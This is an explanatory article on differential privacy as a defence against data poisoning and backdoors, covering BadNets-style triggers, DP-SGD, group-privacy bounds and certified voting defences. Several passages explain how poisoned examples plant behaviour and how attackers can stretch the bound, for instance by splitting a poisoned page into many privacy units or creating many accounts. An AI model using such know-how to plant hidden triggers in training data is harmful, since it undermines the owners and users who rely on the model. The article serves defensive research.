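# Differential privacy in training as a defence against planted model behaviour

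## Data poisoning, backdoors and differentially private training

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any single record in a dataset barely changes the probability of any result of a computation on it, so nobody who sees the result can tell with confidence whether a given record was in the data. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 2006 for queries on databases of personal information, such as hospital admissions, and later extended it to the training of neural networks.

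Machine learning models learn from data that strangers can often write to, such as web pages and crowdsourced labels. An attacker who adds crafted examples to that data may be able to make the finished model do things its owners never wanted. Differentially private training protects privacy by limiting how much any one example can change the model, and this might also limit the effect of an attacker's examples. Researchers dispute whether it does, and for how many examples.

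### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model does what the attacker wants. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020), a survey of such attacks, describes an old case involving SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each message by its words. The attacker sends junk messages full of words that normally appear in legitimate mail, and these messages enter the filter's training data correctly labelled as spam. The filter then counts those words as signs of spam and gives legitimate mail a higher spam score, even though the attacker never altered that mail.

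A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the usual image example in *BadNets*. They started from 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop-sign pictures, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. The model trained on the mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

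In the *BadNets* scenario, a customer outsources the whole training process to the attacker. Differentially private training can't help there, because a dishonest trainer would leave it out. It is a candidate defence against a weaker attacker who supplies data to an honest trainer. A planted behaviour is anything a model does only because of that attacker's examples, with or without a trigger. This includes the spam filter's new tendency to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

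Researchers evaluate these attacks by attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. A good defence would bring the attack success rate close to zero and leave clean accuracy roughly unchanged. Both measures are necessary because a defence can lower the attack success rate by ruining the model's accuracy. An image classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has an attack success rate of about 10% but is useless. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) began with an undefended model that had 91.24% clean accuracy and a 98.1% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

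### The guarantee

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differentially private training, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small additive term δ. A smaller ε, known as the privacy budget, gives a stricter limit. Suppose that, without a certain person's record, one training run in a thousand produces a model that completes a certain sentence with that person's phone number. Including the record can raise this to at most 1.1 in a thousand at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 in a thousand at ε = 1, plus δ in each case. At ε = 10 the permitted factor is about 22,000, so the upper bound on the probability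 exceeds 1 and rules nothing out.

In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) repeat the common advice to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. In the worst case, a procedure could expose each record outright with probability δ, so following this advice keeps the expected number of exposures well under one. They regard ε up to 1 as strong protection and ε up to 10 as reasonable, but admit that the limit of 10 is based more on custom than theory. Above 10, they do not consider the guarantee alone sufficient evidence that the data are anonymous.

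The inequality that defines differential privacy covers every possible record, including one designed to do damage. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) even allows for an adversary who controls all the training data except the protected record. These worst-case assumptions make a privacy guarantee seem relevant to poisoning.

The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record. Abadi and colleagues use one image with its label. The unit can also be everything one person contributed, which gives a far stronger guarantee at the same ε. The unit is harder to define for text, because the standard method protects one sequence of tokens (words or word fragments), and the engineer chooses the sequence length. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that sequences of 32 and 128 tokens give substantially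 different protection under the same (ε, δ) guarantee. They also warn that the guarantee is weaker for content that is repeated in the data.

An attacker benefits when a document is split into several privacy units. A poisoned web page of 1,000 tokens, cut into sequences of 128, makes eight units. Conventions for counting changes also differ. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2025) counts adding or removing a record as one change and replacing a record as two. Under this definition, an attacker who overwrites ten existing examples makes twenty changes, while one who adds ten new examples makes ten.

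### One step of private training

The most widely used method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues set out in a 2016 paper. At each step, ordinary training draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the model's error on that example grows fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the model's parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Nothing limits the length of a gradient, so one unusual example can dominate a step.

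DP-SGD adds clipping and noise. Clipping scales down any gradient longer than a fixed bound C, by dividing the gradient by max(1, length/C); shorter gradients pass through untouched. Take a toy model with two parameters, a batch of three examples and C = 1:

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
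| 3 | (−30, −40) | 50 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Clipping changes the sum of the three gradients from (−28.9, −39.0), which is close to example 3's gradient alone, to (0.5, 0.2). The algorithm then adds to each coordinate a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise setting. With σ = 1, the random numbers might be −0.7 and 1.1, making the sum (−0.2, 1.3). Dividing by the batch size gives about (−0.07, 0.43), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the two parameters change by about +0.007 and −0.043.

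Removing example 3 changes the clipped sum from (0.5, 0.2) to (1.1, 1.0), a shift of exactly 1. Without clipping, the sum would have shifted by 50. No example, however extreme, can shift the clipped sum by more than C, and the noise is about as large as that shift, so an observer can't reliably tell from the noisy sum whether example 3 was there.

In a batch of three examples, the noise is much larger than the gradients, and the model would learn nothing. Real batches are much larger. When a thousand examples pull in the same direction, their gradients, each clipped to a length of 1, can add up to a length of 1,000, while the noise stays the same size. This is how private training can learn what many examples share and still hide what only one contains. Poisoned examples add up in the same way, so fifty of them in a batch, all pulling in the same direction, can shift the sum by 50.

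Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and the engineer has to add up the total. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. Their accounting method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general theorem available before it gives ε ≈ 9.34 for the same run. A published ε is therefore a proven upper bound, and the model may be less sensitive to single examples than the figure suggests.

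Differentially private training usually reduces accuracy. When Ponomareva and colleagues wrote, the best private model for ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 without extra data, against 76.8% for the same architecture with ordinary training. More data and computation narrow the gap. In *VaultGemma*, the VaultGemma Team (2025) released a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from start to finish, and acknowledges that it still trails non-private models.

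PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) is one of two other methods that matter for poisoning. It splits the private data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples, PATE adds noise to the votes, and a "student" model learns from the resulting labels.

Label-only privacy applies the inequality above to datasets that differ only in the label of one example, and treats the rest of each example as public. A simple way to achieve it is to replace each training label with a random one, with a fixed probability, before training.

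### More than one changed example

Attackers seldom stop at one example. The definition still yields a guarantee when k records change at once, under the name of group privacy, and the derivation is short. Get from one dataset to the other by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε and adds at most δ, and every later change multiplies the earlier δ terms as well. The factors combine to e^(kε), and the additive terms form the series δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). Hence the statement in Steinke and Steinke: a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one change satisfies the same inequality for k changes with

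ε replaced by kε, and δ replaced by δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The decay is fast. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ten changed records, the permitted factor is about 22,000 and the slack has grown to about 0.13. With ε = 0.1 the same ten records give a factor of 2.7 and a slack of about 0.00016. The quantity to watch is the product of k and ε. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a user with 20 examples at ε = 2 and arrive at ε = 40, which permits a factor of more than 10¹⁷. (They use a looser formula for δ, but with a factor like that it hardly matters.)

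Poisoning can involve far more examples. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues report that their attack succeeds even when only 10% of the training images are poisoned. In a set of tens of thousands, that puts k in the thousands, where the formula rules out nothing at any ε in normal use. The attack could still fail against private training, because the formula gives only an upper bound on the effect of poisoning.

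### What happens to a planted behaviour

People who recommend differentially private training say it keeps general patterns and loses individual records. *VaultGemma* states that the approach "prevents the memorization of specific, sensitive details". Whether it also stops a model from learning behaviour planted by an attacker is less clear, because planted behaviour fits neither description well. It comes from a small part of the data, as a private detail does, but the examples behind it usually all teach the model the same thing, as those behind a general pattern do.

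Researchers hold four views on whether differentially private training defends against planted behaviour. Some think the privacy guarantee is the defence, because group privacy limits how much an attacker who controls k examples can change the probability of any outcome. Others argue from experiments that private training stops more poisoning than the guarantee covers. Sceptics credit clipping, which engineers can apply without noise or a guarantee, and deny that privacy itself offers any protection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, argue that privacy noise can help the attacker in federated learning, where many participants send model updates instead of data to a central server, because the noise that honest participants add makes a malicious update harder to detect.

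## The argument that the privacy guarantee limits what an attacker can plant

The privacy inequality covers examples that an attacker designs as well as ordinary ones, and group privacy extends it to all k examples that the attacker controls. Whether the attack succeeds depends only on the finished model. For example, the attacker may want a model that reads a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. The inequality applies to the set of all such models, as it does to any other set. When δ = 0, poisoning can therefore multiply the probability that training produces one of these models by at most e^(kε), whatever the poisoned examples look like. A defender who relies on this argument doesn't have to find the poisoned examples or guess the trigger.

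Wu's 2017 blog post, *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, gave an early, informal version of this argument. It uses the Netflix dataset, which has about 100 million ratings of 20,000 films by some 500,000 users. One user could promote a film by rating every other film badly, and differential privacy applied at the level of users would limit the effect of that attack. A large group is harder to stop, because the average film has only about 5,000 ratings and 1% of users acting together could overwhelm the genuine ones.

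Wu defends the focus on small groups by arguing that accounts are often expensive to create, so k grows with the attacker's spending. While kε is small, e^(kε) is close to 1 + kε, so the possible damage grows roughly in proportion to that spending. Wu also raises the objection that the attacker chooses k, so nobody can assume that kε is small. In response, Wu suggests relying on privacy against small groups and catching large ones by other means, such as checking for odd patterns of account creation.

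### The theorem

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) formalised the idea as a theorem in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the training procedure and the distribution of its noise, and may alter, add or delete up to k examples. A cost function C measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants certain test inputs to receive certain labels, C is the model's average loss (its error score) on those inputs with those labels. If the attacker wants a particular set of parameters, C is half the squared distance between the model's parameters and that set. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, later defined C for backdoors as the average loss on triggered inputs that carry the attacker's target label.

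Because training is random, the attacker can only try to make the expected cost small. Call it J(D) for the clean dataset D and J(D̃) for the poisoned one. If C is never negative and training is ε-private with δ = 0, then

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof begins with a single changed example. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over all levels a from zero upwards, of the probability that the quantity exceeds a:

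J(D) = ∫ P[C(M(D)) > a] da.

At each level a, the models that cost the attacker more than a form a set, so the definition of differential privacy applies to it:

P[C(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · P[C(M(D̃)) > a].

Integrating both sides gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D̃), so after one example is changed, the attacker's cost is still at least e^(−ε) times its original value. Each further change multiplies this lower bound by another e^(−ε), so after k changes the cost is at least e^(−kε) · J(D), which proves the theorem.

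Turned around, the theorem gives a minimum size for an attack. An attacker who wants to divide the expected cost by τ must change at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · log τ

examples, with the natural logarithm and the result rounded up. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least seven examples and cutting it to a hundredth takes at least 47. At ε = 1 the figures are one and five. At ε = 8, a budget that researchers often use for neural networks, a single example could be enough for the hundredfold cut, as far as the theorem can tell.

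Ma and colleagues point out that the result holds against a worst-case attacker and for any differentially private training method, including those not yet invented. This defence requires randomness only in training, whereas an earlier one based on differential privacy, which dealt with inputs manipulated at test time, needed the classifier to randomise its predictions.

The theorem does not depend on the size of the training set, so seven poisoned examples in a thousand count the same as seven in a billion. This matters for language models, because a tiny share of their training data can still be a large k.

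### A bound on the success rate

Attack success rates are easier to interpret than costs, and the theorem covers them too. Let C be minus the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. This cost is never positive, and for such costs Ma and colleagues prove that J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D). With s for the expected success rate, reversing the signs gives

s(D̃) ≤ e^(kε) · s(D).

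Suppose a privately trained model with no poison in its data does what the attacker wants on 1% of triggered inputs, through ordinary error. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise this rate to at most about 2.7%. With fifty examples, the limit is about 148 times the original 1%, which is over 100% and so no longer restricts the attacker. With ε = 1, five examples are enough to reach the same limit.

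| Poisoned examples | Limit at ε = 0.01 | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Limit at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1.6% | none |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% | none |
| 50 | 1.6% | none | none |

The version of the bound for non-negative costs still gives a little protection in the empty cells, though too little to reassure most defenders. If the cost is the attack's failure rate, which starts at 99%, fifty poisoned examples at ε = 0.1 must leave at least 0.67% of that rate, so the attack can succeed at most 99.3% of the time.

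The bound also depends on s(D), the attacker's success rate before any planting. If a ten-class classifier guesses at random, that rate is already 10%, and 24 planted examples at ε = 0.1 raise the bound above 100%, where it no longer limits the attacker. Private training usually lowers accuracy, so a stricter privacy budget can raise s(D) while shrinking the multiplier.

The success rate in the theorem is averaged over both test inputs and the random noise in training. A limit of 2.7% therefore allows either a weak effect in every run or a perfect backdoor in one run out of 37. The owner of a model usually trains it once, and that run could be the one with the backdoor. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, therefore class the theorem as a certificate of overall accuracy, distinct from later certificates for single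 predictions.

Working with averages also gives a weaker limit than the guarantee allows. Suppose only one clean training run in a million produces a model that responds to the trigger more than half the time. The privacy inequality applies directly to the probability of this event, so fifty poisoned examples at ε = 0.1 can raise it to at most 148 in a million, even though the limit on the average success rate rules nothing out. For an arbitrary trigger that no clean example contains, one in a million may well be realistic, but confirming such a figure by experiment would require training an enormous number of models.

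### Why δ weakens the bound

DP-SGD and most other practical methods have δ above zero, so the theorem needs a ceiling C̄ on the cost. The proof for one changed example is the same as before, except that the inequality now adds δ at every level a. Integrating this extra term from zero to C̄ gives C̄δ. Without a ceiling, the integral would be infinite and the proof would give no bound. The squared distance to a target set of parameters, for instance, has no ceiling unless the training procedure keeps the parameters within a bounded region.

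For a success rate the ceiling is 1. Let s₀ be the success rate on clean data and sᵢ the rate after i changes. The privacy inequality, applied with the poisoned dataset on the left, gives

sᵢ ≤ e^ε · sᵢ₋₁ + δ.

Applied k times, this builds up the same series of δ terms as in group privacy:

sₖ ≤ e^(kε) · s₀ + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

(In the full version of the paper, the proof for non-positive costs has e^(−ε) in one step where e^ε belongs. The theorem itself is correct and agrees with this formula.) For a non-negative cost the same steps lead to

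J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D) − C̄δ(1 − e^(−kε))/(e^ε − 1).

δ has little effect on the limit when there are few poisoned examples. With ten examples at ε = 0.1, a δ of 10⁻⁵ adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the limit of 2.7%. With fifty examples, it adds 1.4 percentage points, or 14,000 in a million, which is far more than the 148 in a million from the rare-event calculation.

With still more poisoned examples, the guarantee depends on whether δ is zero. When δ = 0, no number of poisoned examples can reduce the attacker's expected cost to zero if it started above zero, so the attack cannot be certain to succeed. When δ is positive, the subtracted term eventually exceeds the first term and the lower bound falls to zero. If the cost is the attack's failure rate, that rate is 99% without poisoning, and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound reaches zero at 93 poisoned examples for ε = 0.1 and at 13 for ε = 1.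 This happens because the definition allows a procedure to break its ε limit outright with probability δ for each changed record, and the guarantee does not prevent the procedure from adopting the attacker's model when it does.

Wu observed that a procedure with ε = 0 and a small δ would be ideal against poisoning, since k changed records could then add at most kδ to any probability, but useful algorithms with ε = 0 are hard to find. Wu also hoped that closer analysis of particular algorithms would give better limits for groups than multiplying ε by k, and research has moved in that direction. A DP-SGD run satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, which can be described by a curve giving the smallest δ for each ε. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, argue that a single pair describes the run too coarsely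 and gives looser bounds than necessary, so they derive their bounds from the full curve.

### Attacks on two private learners

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to test how close a real attacker could get to the bound. They attacked two older methods of making a simple model private, both with δ = 0. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises, while output perturbation trains the model normally and then adds noise to its parameters. The models were logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number.

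The attack picks k training examples and then adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the expected cost. The version that generally worked best picked them by first solving an easier problem, in which it could change the whole dataset with a penalty for each change, and then keeping the k examples that had changed most. It also took the noise into account when adjusting them. The attacker could change an example's numerical features, and in ridge regression its label too, but had to keep both within the range the private learner is designed for.

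One set of experiments used 317 artificial points in a disc, with a diagonal line separating the two classes, and logistic regression at ε = 0.1. The attacker tried to raise the model's loss on an evaluation set that a vertical line divided, to lower that loss, or to move the parameters to a chosen target. Lower costs are better for the attacker in every row:

| Attacker's goal | Cost with 10 points changed | Cost with all 317 changed |
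|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Lower the loss | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Reach the target parameters | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Ma and colleagues judge that ten poisoned points, about 3% of the data, are too few to have a significant effect. The attacks improved steadily as the number of poisoned points rose from 20 to 100. With 100 points, they also improved as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, which weakened the privacy guarantee.

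Two experiments used real data. The first trained logistic regression at ε = 0.1 to recognise abnormal vertebrae in the records of 310 orthopaedic patients. The attacker changed up to 100 records to try to have a cluster of ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae classified as normal. The attack pushed the expected cost below 0.69, the value at which the model is undecided, under both privacy methods. The second trained ridge regression at ε = 1 to predict the quality scores of 1,598 red wines. The attacker wanted one of the worst wines to get a high score, and changing 100 records, or 6.3% of the data, lowered the cost substantially under both methods.

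These results confirm that attacks succeed with enough poisoned data, but most of them barely test the bound, because at their settings it rules out almost nothing. In the wine experiment, the bound would allow 100 changes at ε = 1 to reduce the cost to e^(−100) times its clean value, which is effectively zero. The ten-point attack on the artificial data is the best test, because there the theorem guarantees that at least 37% of the clean cost remains.

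The attacks achieved far less than the theorem permits. With all 317 points changed, the two positive costs in the table could in theory have fallen to less than a trillionth of their clean values. Ma and colleagues write that differential privacy seems to provide "a substantially stronger defense in practice than in theory". They suggest this may be because the bound uses only the privacy property and ignores how the particular model learns, or because their attacks were not good enough.

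The first explanation is quite plausible. Both models include a penalty on large parameters, which limits how confident they can become. Even an attacker who wrote the entire training set would still face some loss on the evaluation set, with or without privacy noise. Part of the gap may therefore have nothing to do with privacy. Oprea and Jagielski (2021) object in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that the experiments include no comparison with models trained without privacy noise, so the experiments can't show how large that part is.

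No general improvement on the theorem is possible, because some private procedures reach its limit. For example, a mail provider might block a sender once a noisy count of complaints exceeds a threshold. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, scaled to make the count private at ε = 0.1. If an innocent sender's real complaints are 39 short of the threshold, the provider blocks that sender with a probability of 1.01%. Ten fake complaints raise this to 2.75%, which is the full factor of e^(10 × 0.1) that the theorem allows. Fifty raise it to 83%. A better bound must therefore use details of a particular training method.

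Real attacks can also get closer to the bound than these did. Xie and colleagues tested an extended version of the bound in federated learning and found it generally tight when the attacker controlled few participants or examples, or used a strong attack.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the noise distribution but not the noise drawn in a given training run. With output perturbation, an attacker who knew in advance which random numbers the trainer would add could aim the underlying model at the target minus those numbers, so that adding the noise would produce the target. The privacy inequality compares two datasets that are fixed before the noise is drawn, so it gives no protection against poison tailored to the noise. An outsider who submits data before training starts can't normally tailor it this way, but the trainer has to keep the random seed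 secret.

The count k must also match the unit of privacy. If the unit is a training sequence, a poisoned web page split into eight sequences counts as k = 8, which at ε = 1 permits a factor of nearly 3,000. Under a per-user guarantee, an attacker who creates many accounts counts as many users.

Finally, the bound covers only poisoned examples that pass through the private mechanism, because the theorem compares two runs of the same private procedure on different data. If a company fine-tunes an ordinary pretrained language model with DP-SGD, for example, the bound applies to poison in the fine-tuning data but not to anything the model learned in pretraining.

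## Certificates that a prediction cannot be changed by a few poisoned examples

A limit on the attacker's average success still allows an occasional training run to produce a perfect backdoor. To guard against this, the owner trains many models on the same data, with fresh noise each time, and gives each input the label that most of them predict. A few bad runs then change the prediction only if they change the majority, and the privacy inequality limits how far k poisoned examples can shift the vote.

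This limit yields a certificate, which is a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a given prediction. The certificate's radius is the largest number of poisoned examples for which the proof holds. Each test input has its own radius, so researchers report certified accuracy at k, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose radius is at least k.

### Why the vote holds

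Take one input. Let p1 be the probability that a training run produces a model that gives this input its most common label, and let p2 be the same probability for the runner-up. Assume for now that δ = 0. The models that choose the top label form a set, so group privacy applies to it, and k poisoned examples can shrink p1 to e^(−kε) · p1 at worst. They can raise p2 to at most e^(kε) · p2. The top label stays ahead as long as

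e^(−kε) · p1 > e^(kε) · p2,

and solving for k gives

k < ln(p1/p2) / (2ε).

The 2 appears because the attacker can lower the leader's share and raise the runner-up's at the same time.

Suppose 90% of runs choose the top label and 5% choose the runner-up, with ε = 0.1. The ratio of the two shares is 18, and its natural logarithm is about 2.89. Dividing by 2ε, or 0.2, gives 14.45, so the radius is 14 poisoned examples. With 14, the top label keeps at least 22.2% of the vote and the runner-up gets at most 20.3%. With 15, the two limits cross and the proof fails. The same vote at ε = 1 has a radius of one. A closer vote of 60% to 30% at ε = 0.1 has a radius of three.

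This simple condition doesn't use the whole guarantee. Group privacy also applies to the models that reject the top label, whose share starts at 10%. Eighteen poisoned examples can raise that share to at most 60.5%, so the top label keeps at least 39.5%, while the runner-up can reach at most 30.2%. The top label therefore still wins the same vote with 18 poisoned examples, without any change to the training.

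For δ above zero, Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction holds when

k < (1/(2ε)) · ln[ (p1(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p2(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

In the example, δ = 10⁻⁵ leaves the radius at 14, but δ = 0.0029, a value they use for small groups of participants, reduces it to 12.

The owner can measure the vote for the certificate on data that may already contain poison, because the privacy inequality works in both directions. If the attacker supplied no more than k examples, the certificate proves that the prediction would have been the same without them, but not that the prediction is correct.

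The certificate applies to any input, including a stop sign with a yellow square on it, and guarantees that the poison has not changed the result of the vote on that input. This stops a backdoor only if models trained on clean data classify the input correctly. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting defences in general rely on the assumption that the trigger does not work on models trained without poison. That assumption seems reasonable for an arbitrary sticker.

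### Participants and examples

Xie and colleagues developed their certificates for federated learning. In one version, the central server clips each participant's update and adds the noise, and the privacy guarantee covers one participant at a time. Here k is the number of dishonest participants, and the certificate holds whatever updates they send. In the other version, participants run DP-SGD on their own data and k is the number of poisoned examples, but the certificate holds only if everyone, including the attacker, follows the training procedure. Xie and colleagues average the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes as in the derivation above. The same proof applies because the scores lie between 0 and 1.

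Their experiments used easy two-class tasks. They trained 1,000 models to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, with the data spread over 200 participants. The largest radius came at ε ≈ 0.63, where the certificate covered about four dishonest participants and clean accuracy was 97%. When k referred to examples instead of participants, and the data was split among ten participants, the largest radius was about 12 images, at ε ≈ 0.36. Only the most robust test images reached either radius.

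The value of δ explains much of the first result. At ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, the formula gives at most 4.5, even for an input on which every model is completely confident. Xie and colleagues follow the convention of setting δ from the number of participants, so δ can't be small with 200 participants.

A stricter privacy budget does not always enlarge the certified radius. Lowering ε makes the multiplier e^(kε) smaller, but it requires more noise, which brings p1 and p2 closer together. Radii therefore peak at an intermediate ε, which was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for judging whether tweets were positive or negative. The bound on the attacker's average cost, however, always tightened as ε fell. At the same ε, a single fixed clipping bound for the whole update certified predictions against the largest number of dishonest participants on MNIST, while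 bounds set at the median update length did better on the other two datasets. Radii also shrank when participants held very different kinds of data, because the shared model was less accurate.

All of this assumes the owner knows p1 and p2, which are probabilities over every possible training run, but in practice they can only be estimated from a sample of runs. Xie and colleagues allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, the leader's share is lowered by 4.8 percentage points and the runner-up's is raised by the same amount. A measured vote of 90% to 5% then counts as 85.2% to 9.8%, and the radius in the worked example falls from 14 to 10. With only 100 runs, the radius would be 6.

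### Counting the poison in each batch

Multiplying ε by k does not account for the random sampling of batches in DP-SGD. If batches average 128 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set, each image has about a 0.26% chance of being in a given batch, so ten poisoned images will almost never influence the same update.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used this kind of sampling to certify single predictions, and reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. According to Saxena and colleagues in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, the proof wrongly assumes that changing up to r examples moves the clipped sum by no more than the clipping bound C. Clipping applies that bound to each example separately, so r examples that pull in the same direction can move the sum by rC. The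 proof therefore does not support the reported guarantees.

Saxena and colleagues also give a corrected version. It treats r poisoned examples as a single example with a higher chance of entering each batch, 1 − (1 − q)^r for a sampling rate q, and divides the noise by r. For ten poisoned images at the sampling rate above, the chance rises to 2.5%, and a noise setting of σ = 3 counts as only 0.3. The corrected version is sound but very pessimistic, because it assumes that whenever one of the ten images enters a batch, all ten do. The true chance that all ten enter a given batch is below one in 10²⁵.

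Their own method avoids this pessimism by giving each possible number of poisoned images in a batch its actual probability. It then adds up the effect of all the training steps numerically and obtains the whole curve δ(ε), and not just one (ε, δ) pair, for a given number of changes. A prediction is safe if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p1 − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p2 − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest share the attacker can give the top label, and the second is one minus the highest share the attacker can give the runner-up. Each term can use whichever point on the curve gives the tightest bound. ε can be negative, which brings in the inequality for models that reject the top label. For the earlier example with δ = 0, this condition gives the better radius of 18.

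An attacker who can make R changes may add some examples and remove others, so the method checks every split between additions and removals and uses the worst case. Saxena and colleagues prove that the result is tight for DP-SGD, meaning that no certificate based only on the clipping, sampling and noise can be stronger.

The gain is easy to estimate for their CIFAR-10 settings (σ = 3, a batch size of 128 and eight passes through the data). They observe that at such settings the randomly sampled noise acts almost like ordinary Gaussian noise. Over the whole run, each added or removed image then shifts the outcome by about √(8 × 0.00256)/3 ≈ 0.048 standard deviations. A vote of 90% to 5% can withstand a shift of 1.46 standard deviations, half the distance between those two points on a normal curve, so the radius is about 30 images. The same run satisfies differential privacy with roughly ε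 = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and from that single pair Xie and colleagues' formula certifies only nine images.

The curve also lets the owner combine private training with other sources of randomness. Saxena and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the test image as well, and certify that a prediction stays the same even when the training data is poisoned and the input is also slightly altered. In one of their MNIST experiments, the test image may move by a distance of 0.2, while turning a single pixel from black to white moves it by 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The certificate therefore covers faint triggers, but the owner still has to assume that a visible sticker would not change a clean model's prediction.

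### Voting without privacy noise

A vote among models can be robust without privacy noise. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into separate parts, train one ordinary model on each, and let the models vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains that a hash of each example's content determines which part it joins, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any other example to a different part. PATE also splits its data into separate parts, but adds noise to the votes.

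An inserted example falls in only one part of the training data, so it can change only one model's vote. Moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so k insertions can't overturn a lead of more than 2k votes. For example, if 100 models vote 90 to 5, the lead is 85, and up to 42 insertions can't change the prediction. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so it can change two votes.

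This certificate is deterministic. It needs no confidence level, because the owner counts all the votes there are.

Saxena and colleagues show that Deep Partition Aggregation fits the definition of differential privacy if we treat it as a procedure that draws one of the N parts at random and trains on it. One changed example affects the outcome with probability 1/N, so the procedure satisfies the privacy inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. Wu thought this kind of guarantee ideal against poisoning but hard to achieve in a useful algorithm. Taking a vote among models trained on all the parts makes such an algorithm useful. The guarantee is worthless for privacy, however, because the procedure may expose everything in the part it draws. With 100 parts, δ is 0.01, which is 500 times 1/n for the n = 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

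Every certificate so far relies on the differential privacy inequality, but the values of ε and δ that stop poisoning do not necessarily protect anybody's data. This matters for the claim that the privacy guarantee is itself the defence.

The published radii are hard to compare directly:

| Source | Task | What k counts | Radius | Who reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | MNIST, zeros against ones | participants, out of 200 | about 4 | the most robust test images |
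| Xie and colleagues | MNIST, zeros against ones | poisoned images | about 12 | the most robust test images |
| Levine and Feizi | MNIST | inserted images | over 500 | at least half of test images |
| Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 | inserted images | 9 | at least half of test images |

Even so, differences in set-up can't easily explain the gap on MNIST. The radii that Levine and Feizi report for typical images are about forty times larger than Xie and colleagues' best-case figures.

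That strength depends on how easy MNIST is. To survive 500 insertions, the winning label must lead by more than 1,000 votes. This requires more than 1,000 models, each trained on about 60 of the 60,000 images. A model can learn something from 60 digits, but a CIFAR-10 model trained on so few photographs would be close to guessing. The owner therefore has to split CIFAR-10 into fewer, larger parts, and the radius falls to nine. Private training avoids this particular trade-off because every model learns from the full dataset, but its drawback is that each model's radius depends on noise added during training.

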